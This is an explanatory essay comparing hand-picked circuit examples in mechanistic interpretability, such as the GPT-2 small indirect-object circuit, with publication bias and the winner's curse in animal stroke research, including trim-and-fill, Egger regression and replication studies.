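# Hand-picked circuit examples and publication bias: how selected successes mislead in interpretability and in animal research

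## Background: circuits, animal experiments and samples chosen for their results

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of what it has found so far comes from case studies, in which a research group picks one behaviour of one network, traces the components that produce it, and publishes the account when the tracing succeeds. A case study presented because the analysis worked and reads clearly is a showcase example. Someone who has read a few of these still has to judge whether the same methods would explain the whole network or whether the researchers found the few parts where they work. The findings also may not hold for other networks.

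*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking, meaning results shown only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples, among the field's pitfalls. Animal studies in biomedicine have a similar problem. Experiments in which a treatment worked are more likely to be published than those in which it had no effect, and researchers have quantified the resulting distortion, known as publication bias. Whether the two kinds of selection do the same damage depends on what each kind of study measures, so this section describes both.

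### The indirect object identification circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out one behaviour. The usual example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and has to supply the next word, which should be the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and found that the model ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 cases. They chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and can be solved by a simple procedure, which consists of finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and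 outputting the one that is left.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others, and the positions it draws on most heavily are the ones it "attends" to. The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven groups, and the sample sentence shows the division of labour:

- Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went".
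- Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads act at the second "John". The former attend to the first "John", the latter to the word after it, and both pass on the signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the final "to". They pick up that signal and turn the attention of the next group away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads, also at the final "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
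- Negative Name Mover Heads push the other way and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they serve as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Backup Name Mover Heads normally do little of this work, but take over when the Name Movers are out of action.

A map like this comes from interventions. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and on a corrupted prompt, which does not. She stores the activations, the numbers that each component passes on, and then repeats one of the runs with a single component's activation taken from the other. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, distinguish two directions. A corrupted activation in the clean run shows whether the behaviour needs the component. A clean activation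 in the corrupted run shows whether the component is enough to bring some of the behaviour back, and for this direction Lan and colleagues give the usual score of a component k:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

Here F is any measure of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues put corrupted activations into clean runs. They used path patching, a finer variant that changes a head's output only along a chosen route to a chosen later component. They first looked for the heads that directly affect the output, then for the heads that affect those, and so worked back towards the input. Their corrupted sentences kept the template but contained three unrelated names, so there was no single sensible answer.

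Tracing yields a candidate circuit, and ablation tests it. Ablating a component means removing or replacing its activity to see how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value on another prompt (resampling). Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average value as a constant. They instead used means over the three-name sentences from the same template, which erase which name a head passes on but preserve the fact that it passes on a name. They then ablated every attention head outside the circuit this way and checked whether the remaining model still preferred "Mary".

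A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behavior on its own, and a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. A language model gives every possible next word a score, or logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the subject's logit from the indirect object's and averaged this difference over their sentences. The full model averaged 3.56, and a sentence with exactly that difference has odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The circuit averaged 3.10, which corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1. Its average was 0.46, or 13%, lower than the full model's, which is the source of the often-repeated statement that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

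Wang and colleagues measured that 87% without ablating the feed-forward layers, the network's other main type of component. When they knocked out all of those layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are a circuit within the attention part of the network that depends on the rest of the network to work. They also set a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or in whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect.

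An average can also hide poor results in a minority of cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reran the 26-head circuit and measured a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. (They first subtract the score of an empty circuit, so their scale differs from that of the 87%.) Under mean ablation, the circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the sentences wrong, so these errors barely affect the average. By this test, the circuit is a good account of how the model succeeds but a much worse account of its behaviour in general.

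GPT-2 small is old and was already tiny beside the leading models of 2022, but it serves here as the standard test case. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls the task a "standardized benchmark", and Wang and colleagues compare their narrow, detailed study to work on model organisms in biology. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison, but argue that the models used so far, including GPT-2, meet only some of the conditions for a good model organism. A good one would be cheap, open, representative of many systems, and available in several copies trained from different random starting points on public data.

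### An animal efficacy experiment

An experiment on a stroke drug shows the corresponding parts of an animal study. Researchers block an artery supplying the brain in a group of rats, then give half of them the drug and the other half, the control group, an inert solution. After a day or so, they measure the volume of dead brain tissue, called the infarct, in each rat. Assigning the rats to the two groups at random makes it likely that a difference between the groups comes from the drug. Assessors who do not know which rats received the drug cannot bias their measurements towards the hoped-for result.

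The result is an effect size, which measures how large the difference is, not whether it is statistically significant. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten control animals have a mean infarct of 200 cubic millimetres and ten treated animals a mean of 150, with a standard deviation of 60 in both groups. The effect is then a reduction of 50 cubic millimetres, or 25%. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives 0.83, which can be compared with results from laboratories that measure on different scales. With so few animals, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 106 cubic millimetres to an increase of 6, so the drug could be very effective or have no benefit at all.

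By the usual convention, this experiment failed to show an effect. With groups of this size and this much spread, the observed reduction would have to exceed about 56 cubic millimetres to be significant. A reader who sees only the significant results from experiments like this one will therefore see only reductions larger than that, whatever the drug's true effect.

Animal research and circuit analysis both sample at two levels. The lower level is the animals in an experiment or the prompts in a circuit analysis, and the upper level is the experiments or circuits in a literature. Wang and colleagues used many prompts, so their average is precise for sentences from their templates. But they studied only one task in one network, which gives a sample of one at the upper level, and more sentences from the same 15 templates would not increase it.

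### Existence, prevalence and presence in other networks

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that interpretability methods can work locally and fail in deployment because the evidence addresses a different question from the one the claim implies. Three claims about a showcase example are easy to confuse. An existence claim is that a mechanism operates in at least one stated case. A prevalence claim is about the share of a defined set of cases in which a mechanism operates or an analysis succeeds. The third claim is that the mechanism is also present in other networks.

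An existence claim needs only one good case, even if somebody picked that case because it worked. If GPT-2 small uses Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads to complete these sentences, that is true however Wang and colleagues came to look there. The case itself must be studied carefully, with interventions rather than correlations, a stated measure and a stated set of prompts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the interventions needed to establish such claims. They look for small sets of attention heads that carry the answer at the last word of the prompt. To test a set, they replace its outputs with those from a run on a different sentence and check whether the model switches to that sentence's answer. "At most k heads suffice" is an existential claim, so a single successful set establishes it. In seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters,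 they certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. "No smaller set suffices" is a universal claim, so proving it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

Even an existence claim can be wrong if the selection happens inside the analysis. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of scoring many candidate sets on the same batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any set passes. This accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time on 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time on 2,000 prompts, because with many candidates some set will score well by luck. Testing the chosen set on fresh prompts, or using a test that allows for the number of candidates, removes the problem. The claims of He and colleagues are also much narrower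 than that of Wang and colleagues, who assign roles to 26 heads at several positions. Each of those roles needs its own evidence.

To support a prevalence claim, researchers must define the set of cases (the sampling frame), draw from it without regard to how the analysis will turn out, decide what counts as success, and report the failures along with the successes. Hand-picked successes cannot stand in for this. Suppose circuit analysis would succeed on a share p of a network's behaviours. If a group draws ten behaviours at random, the probability that all ten analyses succeed is p to the tenth power, which is about 35% if p is 0.9 and about 0.1% if p is 0.5. Ten successes out of ten would then be strong evidence for the higher figure. But if the group kept trying until it had ten successes to show, readers would see ten successes in either case and could learn only that p is not zero. Reporting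 the number of abandoned attempts would restore most of the missing information, provided the behaviours were drawn fairly.

For the indirect object circuit, prevalence could refer to either of two frames, the set of sentences or the set of things GPT-2 small can do. The 15 templates are a frame of sorts for the sentences, which are drawn from them at random, but the researchers chose the templates themselves, and English has many other ways to mention a giver and a receiver. There is no agreed list of the things GPT-2 small can do, and the circuit covers just one of them, picked in part because a simple procedure solves the task. (For attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that led a model to one output on one prompt, the natural frame is a set of prompts.) The 87% is an average effect over sentences, so it isn't a prevalence figure in either sense, and it would be the same whether one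 behaviour in ten or nine in ten had a circuit that anyone could describe.

To find out whether a circuit is present in other networks, researchers need to examine a sample of networks, and they must first decide what would count as finding the same circuit twice. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the number of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the tenth head of layer nine to do the same job in two models. He proposes comparing circuits by their function, their position, the stage of training at which they appear, their relations to other components and their geometry. These criteria can give different answers. In nine training runs at each of four model sizes, heads that attend to the preceding word appeared at around the same point in training, after about a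 thousand steps, but their location varied considerably more.

Wang and colleagues looked only briefly beyond their own model. In GPT-2 medium they again found a small number of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some of these did not attend to the two names, which suggests something more complicated than Name Movers. A later and broader comparison, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), covers three sizes of GPT-2 plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each of the six models, it reports a low-dimensional part of the activations where an intervention reverses the answer. The agreement is weaker for individual heads. He and colleagues examined a small sample of six networks: OpenAI's GPT-2 small, on which the standard example is based, and five models of the same architecture that another project had trained from different random seeds. All six solve the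 task with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy. At a success threshold of 90%, two heads were enough to carry the answer in each of the five, but GPT-2 small needed three. At 95%, even the five no longer agreed with each other, although they differ only in their seeds.

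## How unpublished results and small samples inflated effects in animal research

Experiments like the invented stroke study above, with ten rats in each group, give a significant result only if the drug appears to shrink the infarct by more than about 56 cubic millimetres. If the true reduction is 30, some experiments will pass that threshold by luck, and their estimates will be nearly twice the true effect or more. If only these experiments are published, readers will greatly overestimate the drug's effect, even though every laboratory measured carefully and reported its result honestly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An estimate selected for being large or significant tends to be too large.

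### The winner's curse in numbers

How bad the curse is depends on the number of animals and the true effect. Dividing 30 cubic millimetres by the standard deviation of 60 gives a true standardized effect, δ, of 0.5. With n animals in each group, the estimate d varies around δ with a standard error (SE) of about √(2/n), which is 0.447 for ten animals. If d follows a normal distribution, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level counts a benefit as significant when d exceeds c = 1.96 × 0.447 = 0.877. (The exact t-test sets the bar at 0.94, which corresponds to the 56 cubic millimetres.) The probability of clearing the bar is the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists:

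power = P(d > c) = P(Z > (0.877 − 0.5)/0.447) = P(Z > 0.84) ≈ 0.20

Z here is a standard normal variable. Four out of five such experiments will miss the effect. The average estimate among the successful ones is the mean of a normal distribution with everything below c cut off, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve:

E(d | d > c) = δ + SE × φ(0.84)/P(Z > 0.84) = 0.5 + 0.447 × 0.280/0.200 ≈ 1.13

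The significant experiments therefore overstate the effect by a factor of more than two. Pooling more of them doesn't help, because their average settles ever more precisely on 1.13. Larger groups do help, as the same calculation for other group sizes shows:

| Animals per group | Power | Mean significant estimate (true effect 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 1.55 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.83 |
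| 64 | 81% | 0.56 |

The winner's curse also hides differences between treatments. With ten animals per group, true effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 produce significant estimates that average 1.07, 1.13 and 1.28. Readers who saw only such results could hardly tell a weak treatment from one five times as strong. When the true effect is 0.2, about one significant result in nine would point in the wrong direction.

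Significant results from small samples also overstate effects in real data. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* reports a resampling analysis of the link between brain lesions and behavioural deficits in people. About 37% of random samples of 30 people gave a significant result, and in those the lesions explained 26% of the variation in deficits on average, compared with 7% in the non-significant samples. In samples of 90 or more people, the average for significant results was 11 to 13%.

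Researchers sometimes find a significant result especially impressive when it comes from a small study, because the effect showed up despite the small sample. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* discusses this as a known fallacy. Small studies have more noise, and noise can push the estimate of a small effect past the significance threshold.

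### Statistical power in neuroscience

The example's power of 20% is close to what surveys have found. In *Power failure*, Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) estimated the power of published neuroscience studies on people and animals. They used every meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) from 2011 that a large citation database had labelled as neuroscience. According to Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of research, they had 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses, with a median power of 21%.

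Calculating power requires assuming a true effect, and Button and colleagues used the pooled estimate from each meta-analysis. If selection had already inflated that estimate, the real power was even lower. Their median of 21% is also a poor guide to power in any one branch of the field. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* quotes their range for the median as about 8% to about 31%. The 21% figure led to a long debate, and *Power-up* reanalyses the data with mixture modelling, a technique for finding subgroups of studies with different typical values.

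Newer figures exist mainly for research on people. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* covers 3,801 articles in psychology, cognitive neuroscience and medicine, and estimates the average power to detect a medium effect (0.5) at 49%. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen found 48% power for medium effects in 70 studies.

Low power also makes it more likely that a significant result is false. Suppose researchers test 100 treatments, of which 20 work. With 20% power, they will detect four of the 20, and chance will produce about four significant results among the 80 that don't work, so about half of the apparent discoveries will be false. With 80% power, they would detect 16, and only about one discovery in five would be false.

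### Funnel plots, Egger regression and trim-and-fill

Statisticians can look for signs of selective publication even though they cannot average results that were never shared. Selection affects imprecise experiments most, which leaves a pattern among the published ones.

In a funnel plot, each experiment is a point, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision (one divided by the standard error) on the vertical axis. Precise experiments sit close together at the top, while imprecise ones scatter widely at the bottom. The imprecise ones should underestimate the effect as often as they overestimate it, so the plot looks like an upside-down funnel. If laboratories don't publish small experiments with disappointing results, the bottom left corner is empty.

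Egger regression turns this lopsidedness into a number. Let E be an experiment's estimate and s its standard error. If all experiments estimate the same true effect θ, then E = θ + s × e, where e is random noise that averages zero. Dividing by s gives:

E/s = θ × (1/s) + e

A plot of E/s against precision should therefore follow a straight line through the origin with slope θ. If imprecise experiments overstate the effect by an amount proportional to their standard error, a × s, dividing by s leaves a constant a, and the line crosses the vertical axis at a instead of at zero. Egger's test checks whether that intercept differs from zero by more than would be expected by chance.

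Trim-and-fill goes further and estimates what the missing experiments would have done to the average:

1. Calculate the average effect, remove the experiments that contribute most to the asymmetry around it, and calculate the average again.
2. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. The last average is the new centre.
3. Put the removed experiments back, and give each one an invented partner with the same precision, at the same distance from the centre on the other side.
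4. Average the enlarged set. The number of invented partners is the estimate of how many experiments are missing.

In a made-up example, five experiments, counted equally for simplicity, report infarct reductions of 18, 20, 22, 40 and 50%, an average of 30%. Removing the 50 lowers the average to 25%, and removing the 40 lowers it to 20%, with the remaining three results symmetrical around that average. The procedure then restores the 40 and 50 and adds their mirror images around 20, which are 0 and −10. The average of all seven is 20%. The method assumes that the missing results mirror the published ones, which nobody can check without finding them.

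### Sixteen stroke treatments

Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, applied these three methods to animal experiments on acute ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. They knew of no earlier estimate of how much publication bias inflates effects in animal models of human disease. Their data covered 16 treatments and came from CAMARADES, an international collaboration that collects and pools animal studies. The underlying reviews had found 514 publications and 11 unpublished communications, which together described 1,359 experiments on 19,956 animals. Only ten publications, or 2%, reported no significant effect on infarct size.

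Together, the experiments showed that treatment reduced infarct size by 31.3% (95% confidence interval 29.7 to 32.8%). Trim-and-fill added 214 missing experiments and lowered the estimate to 23.8% (22.2 to 25.5%). Sena and colleagues estimate that the missing experiments used about 3,600 animals.

| Treatment | Experiments | Reported reduction | After trim-and-fill | Experiments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
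| Estrogens | 99 | 26.7% | 11.9% | 24% |
| FK506 (tacrolimus) | 96 | 32.0% | 21.9% | 30% |
| Growth factors | 128 | 29.7% | 25.1% | 14% |
| Hypothermia | 222 | 43.5% | 35.4% | 20% |
| Interleukin-1 receptor antagonist | 44 | 38.2% | 25.4% | 36% |
| Melatonin | 29 | 42.1% | 41.0% | 14% |
| Nicotinamide | 57 | 29.2% | 21.8% | 24% |
| Nitric oxide donors | 40 | 21.4% | 14.0% | 25% |
| Nitric oxide synthase inhibitors | 148 | 22.2% | 14.7% | 13% |
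| Tissue plasminogen activator (tPA) | 256 | 22.5% | 19.9% | 5% |
| Other clot-dissolving drugs | 26 | 46.6% | no change | 0 |
| Minocycline | 25 | 30.9% | no change | 0 |
| NXY-059 | 29 | 43.8% | no change | 0 |
| Piracetam and related drugs | 14 | 29.6% | no change | 0 |
| Stem cells | 112 | 29.6% | no change | 0 |
| Tirilazad | 34 | 31.9% | no change | 0 |
| All together | 1,359 | 31.3% | 23.8% | 16% |

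The correction varied widely between treatments. It was 1.1 percentage points for melatonin, an overstatement of 2.7%, but 14.8 points for estrogens, whose published effect was more than twice the adjusted one. Sena and colleagues found no link between the number of experiments on a treatment and the size of its overstatement. They also warned against reading the adjusted figure for any single treatment as its true effect, because most of the individual data sets were too small.

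The pooled result is easy to misquote. Sena and colleagues' overstatement of 31% is the difference of about 7.5 points as a share of the adjusted effect (7.5/23.8). The same difference is only about a quarter of the reported effect (7.5/31.3). Yet van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010), in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, a companion article by some of the same researchers, write that publication bias may account for a third or more of the efficacy reported, and Martić-Kehl, Schibli and Schubiger (2012), in *Can animal data predict human outcome?*, repeat the claim in similar words. If a third of the reported effect were bias, the adjusted figure would be about 21%. The percentage of experiments missing also depends on the denominator. The 214 missing experiments equal 16% of those the reviewers found, but 14% of all those that researchers had presumably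 carried out.

### Other reasons for a lopsided funnel

Asymmetry in a funnel plot shows that imprecise experiments report larger effects, but unpublished failures are only one possible reason. Careless experiments may be both less precise and more biased, smaller experiments may use higher doses, or one outcome measure may give larger and noisier effects than another. Sena and colleagues scored the publications on a ten-item quality checklist and found no relation between quality and precision. They also restricted the analysis to infarct size, which removes differences between outcome measures. They argue that in animal research, unlike in clinical trials, precision depends more on biological variation and measurement error than on the number of subjects, so there is less reason to expect imprecise experiments to differ systematically in design. They think their estimate of publication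 bias is more likely too low than too high, because they included experiments on ineffective doses and late treatment, whose weak and imprecise results would fill the part of the plot that publication bias leaves empty.

Mixing 16 treatments with different effects can't explain much of this result. If the stronger treatments happened to have the less precise experiments, the combined funnel would be lopsided even with no experiments missing. But analysing each treatment separately gives a total of 205 missing experiments, close to the 214 from the pooled data.

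The two methods disagreed, with Egger regression indicating asymmetry for all 16 treatments and trim-and-fill for only ten. By eye, only hypothermia and tPA, the two largest data sets, had an obvious funnel shape. Sena and colleagues suggest that trim-and-fill lacks power when there are few publications. The median was 27 publications for the ten treatments it flagged and 10.5 for the other six. Low power could explain why it didn't flag piracetam, which had 14 experiments from five sources, but it doesn't explain the result for stem cells. Trim-and-fill found nothing missing among 112 stem cell experiments from 46 sources, yet it flagged melatonin with only 29 experiments from 12. So the methods disagree on at least one treatment for some other reason, and the evidence that a bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

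Unpublished null results can exist even when trim-and-fill makes no correction. The method left the drug NXY-059's reported effect of 43.8% unchanged, but a separate review of individual animal data had located four unpublished experiments on the drug, two of which had found no effect.

Flaws within an experiment can also inflate its result, even if all similar experiments are published. An investigator who knows which rats received the drug may measure their outcomes with bias, give them better care, or find a reason to exclude the ones that did badly. Van der Worp and colleagues collected reviews of animal studies on stroke, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis and other conditions. Generally, a third of the studies or fewer reported random allocation, and fewer still reported blinded assessment of the outcome. In one review of 45 stroke studies, only one study mentioned predefined criteria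 for excluding animals.

How much randomization and blinding matter is less clear. In emergency medicine, animal studies that did not report randomization or blinding had more than three times the odds of a positive result. A review of hypothermia for stroke likewise found much larger effects in experiments without these safeguards. But when researchers combined 13 meta-analyses of experimental stroke, with 15,635 animals, neither randomization nor blinded assessment made a significant difference. Only allocation concealment (hiding the next assignment from whoever places the animals in groups) did. These comparisons depend on what the articles report, and some authors seem to have described picking rats out of a cage by hand as randomization.

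### Too many significant results

Researchers can also detect selection by counting significant results. If ten experiments each have 20% power, about two should be significant, so six would need explaining. In *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases*, Tsilidis, Panagiotou and colleagues (2013) applied this check to 4,445 comparisons between treated and control animals, from 160 meta-analyses on six conditions, including stroke, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. The typical comparison involved 16 animals in total. Since nobody knows the true effects, they used the most precise experiment in each meta-analysis as the best available estimate, calculated every experiment's power to detect an effect of that size, and added up these values to get the expected number of significant results.

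They expected 919 significant results and found 1,719. The expected number implies an average power of 21%, the same as Button and colleagues' median. When they used the pooled effect of each meta-analysis instead, the expected number rose to 1,450, still fewer than they found. This second calculation may understate the excess, because any inflation in the pooled effects makes the experiments look more powerful than they were.

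The data came from the CAMARADES database, so the stroke experiments overlap with those of Sena and colleagues and don't independently confirm their findings. But the count can be used to check the role of study quality. Under the first assumption, there were 2.1 times as many significant results as expected among randomized experiments, and 1.9 times as many among the rest. Blinded assessment made equally little difference. Better design evidently did not remove the excess, which suggests that researchers report results selectively.

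Real differences between experiments account for some of the excess of significant results, however. If a drug works at one dose and fails at another, no single effect size gives the right expected number of significant results. In the meta-analyses whose experiments broadly agreed, Tsilidis and colleagues counted 264 significant results against 217 expected, and they found no excess when they calculated the expected number from the pooled effect. Nearly all of the excess came from the meta-analyses with inconsistent results, where selective reporting and real differences are hard to tell apart.

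The count also suggests that selection acts more on whole papers than on individual experiments. Only 2% of the publications Sena and colleagues reviewed lacked a significant effect on the infarct, but in the wider collection 626 of 1,403 individual stroke comparisons (45%) were significant. Most papers contain several experiments, and many negative results are published alongside a positive one, while papers with only negative results are much rarer.

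Eight of the 160 meta-analyses found a significant effect, included more than 500 animals, and showed no sign of bias on either Egger's test or the count. Melatonin for stroke was among them, and it also had the smallest correction in Sena and colleagues' analysis. Members of the same research group then tested melatonin in an animal study designed to avoid the usual sources of bias and found no significant effect. One negative study doesn't settle whether melatonin works, but it shows that a treatment whose literature passes these checks can still fail a direct test.

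### From approved protocol to publication

All of these methods infer the missing results from the published ones. In the Netherlands, a committee has to approve an animal experiment before it starts, which leaves a record of experiments that nobody selected for their outcome. Van der Naald, Wenker and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rate in preclinical research*, used such records from three departments of the University Medical Center Utrecht. They identified 67 protocols approved in 2008 or 2009 that researchers had carried out, and searched for resulting publications up to 2016. A further search in 2019 found no new ones. Of these protocols, 46% had led to at least one full paper, and 60% to a paper or a conference abstract.

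The proportion of animals reported was much lower. The projects had used 5,590 animals, and the publications described 1,471 of them, or 26%. Most of the unreported animals came from projects that did publish something. The 40 projects with a publication had used 4,402 animals, 79% of the total, and accounted for about 2,900 of the roughly 4,100 that went unreported. Small animals such as mice and rats were the least likely to be reported, with 23% appearing in print, compared with 52% of pigs, dogs and sheep.

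Three departments of one hospital are a small sample, but a larger German study found a similar publication rate for projects. Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues (2019), in *Publication rates in animal research*, followed 210 protocols from two university medical centres and found that 67% had led to a publication, or 58% if doctoral theses are not counted.

If laboratories lost results at random, the published effects would be less precise but still correct on average. They become distorted only when the outcome influences what gets published. When van der Naald and colleagues surveyed the researchers, a lack of statistical significance was among the most frequent reasons given for not publishing. Results lost for other reasons may help explain why 40% of the Utrecht projects led to no publication, while trim-and-fill estimated that 14% of stroke experiments were missing. Trim-and-fill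 detects missing experiments only if their absence makes the funnel plot lopsided, so it misses results that went unpublished for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a technical failure. The two figures also cover different fields and different units, since one project can contain many experiments.

### Repeating published experiments

A more direct way to measure inflation is to repeat published experiments and report every result. Only the original estimates have passed through selection, so on average the difference between the original and new estimates should show how much selection added, provided that the second laboratory reproduces the conditions of the first.

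In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, researchers repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. Ellis (2022) summarises the results in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. Of the 158 effects tested, 136 had been positive in the original papers. When these were repeated, 43% were significant in the same direction, 49% were not significant, and 7% were significant in the opposite direction. The new effect was smaller than the original in 92% of cases, and the median effect size was 85% lower. Of the effects that were originally null, 73% stayed null.

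The most recent estimate comes from the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*. The cancer project had concentrated on highly cited papers, but the Initiative chose experiments at random from Brazilian articles published between 1998 and 2017 that used one of three common methods: a laboratory measurement of living cells, a laboratory measurement of gene activity, or the elevated plus maze, which tests anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications. A committee that could not see the results accepted 90 of the replications as valid, covering 45 experiments.

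Between 20 and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. In 41 of the 45, the effect was smaller in the replication. The Initiative expresses an effect as the ratio between the means of the two groups, and the median original ratio was 1.71 times the one in the replications. For the rodent maze, it was 2.01 times. The median percentage difference between the groups fell from 80% to 8%.

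Part of that fall is due to the winner's curse, because the Initiative selected only experiments with a significant result. Some shrinkage was therefore inevitable, even if Brazilian laboratories had published every experiment. In the example with ten animals per group, selection for significance alone would make the effect fall by 56% on repetition, from 1.13 to 0.5. A fall of 85 or 90% would require much weaker true effects or additional causes.

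Laboratories departed from the agreed protocol in 95% of the replications, often because cells or animals behaved unexpectedly. Measurements also varied more in the replications than in the published experiments, which reduced the replications' power. But when the Initiative kept only the experiments that still had at least 80% power, the replication rates were 26 to 38%, so low power does not fully explain the failures to replicate. The original result was also typically 1.21 times as far from the replications of the same experiment as they were from each other. Selective publication, selective reporting within a paper or small original samples would produce this gap, whereas ordinary differences between laboratories would not.

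### Why treatments failed in patients

Stroke researchers took up these questions largely because so many treatments had worked in animals and then failed in people. Van der Worp and colleagues count about 500 treatments that reportedly protected the brains of animals, but only aspirin and very early treatment with alteplase, a form of tPA, had proved effective in patients. NXY-059 had nearly twice the reported effect of tPA in animals (43.8% versus 22.5%), but it failed in a large clinical trial.

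Publication bias is unlikely to be the main cause of this record. Trim-and-fill lowers the average reduction in infarct size from 31.3% to 23.8%, which would still be a worthwhile benefit in patients. Even if the true correction is twice as large, most of the treatments should have shown some benefit, unless the animals were poor predictors of how patients would respond for other reasons. Martić-Kehl and colleagues describe several such reasons. The animals were mostly young and healthy, while stroke patients are often old and have diabetes or high blood pressure. Some animals received the drug within ten minutes of the stroke, but patients in trials received it up to 24 hours after theirs. Van der Worp and colleagues add that some of the clinical trials were too small to detect a real benefit.

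## How circuit examples come to be chosen

The Utrecht researchers could count unreported animals because a committee had approved every project in advance. Circuit analyses don't need such approval, so readers have to infer from published papers how a showcase example was selected. Selection can occur when researchers choose which behaviour to study, which prompts to elicit it with, which components to show, and which finished projects to write up. Papers often document the first three choices, but the evidence on unwritten projects is only anecdotal.

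### Behaviours with a simple solution

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because a simple procedure solves it. This is a sensible way to start, since knowing one way to do a task gives a researcher a hypothesis to test. But success on such a task is a poor guide to other behaviours. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Tasks picked for their simplicity leave out the problems that nobody knows how to solve with a hand-written procedure, and Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher and one of Sharkey's co-authors, has pointed out that people use neural networks mainly for such problems.

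Casper also complains that well-known circuit papers do not explain in detail how they selected their tasks. He suggests that some of their results could therefore amount to p-hacking, or trying many analyses and reporting the ones that come out well. This is only a suspicion, since he does not identify any abandoned tasks. A list of the tasks each group tried and dropped would show whether he is right.

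A network can solve a simple task in a way that nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Choosing easy tasks probably raises the share of analyses that succeed, but researchers may still find mechanisms they didn't expect.

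### Neurons and circuits in an image network

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) argued that many neurons in an image-recognition network detect recognisable things, such as curves or dog heads, and that the connections between them form circuits people can understand. In one example, a car detector combines the outputs of neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The paper called its general claims speculative and supported them with a few worked examples.

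Casper objects that Olah and colleagues picked these examples from a very large number of neurons and connections without correcting for how many candidates there were. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a hundred arbitrary groups of connected neurons would look like a meaningful circuit by chance. A researcher who looks through 500 groups will find about five convincing ones, even if none means anything. The simplest statistical correction divides the significance threshold by the number of candidates, so for 500 groups a 5% threshold becomes 0.01%. This correction requires a count of the candidates and a measure of how likely each one is to look that convincing by chance. Judging that some pictures and weights fit together provides neither.

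Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is weak evidence that the full network was using it, because deleting weights may be enough to create one. Casper cites an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who "trained" networks just by deleting the weights that did not help with a task.

Casper makes the same criticism of feature visualizations, which are images generated to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The cover of a 2017 article on feature visualization by Olah and colleagues shows images that are easy to describe. Casper compares them with visualizations from a public collection. He considers these typical, and they are much harder to make sense of. The comparison is only suggestive, because the article used GoogLeNet and his examples come from a later network, Inception-v4.

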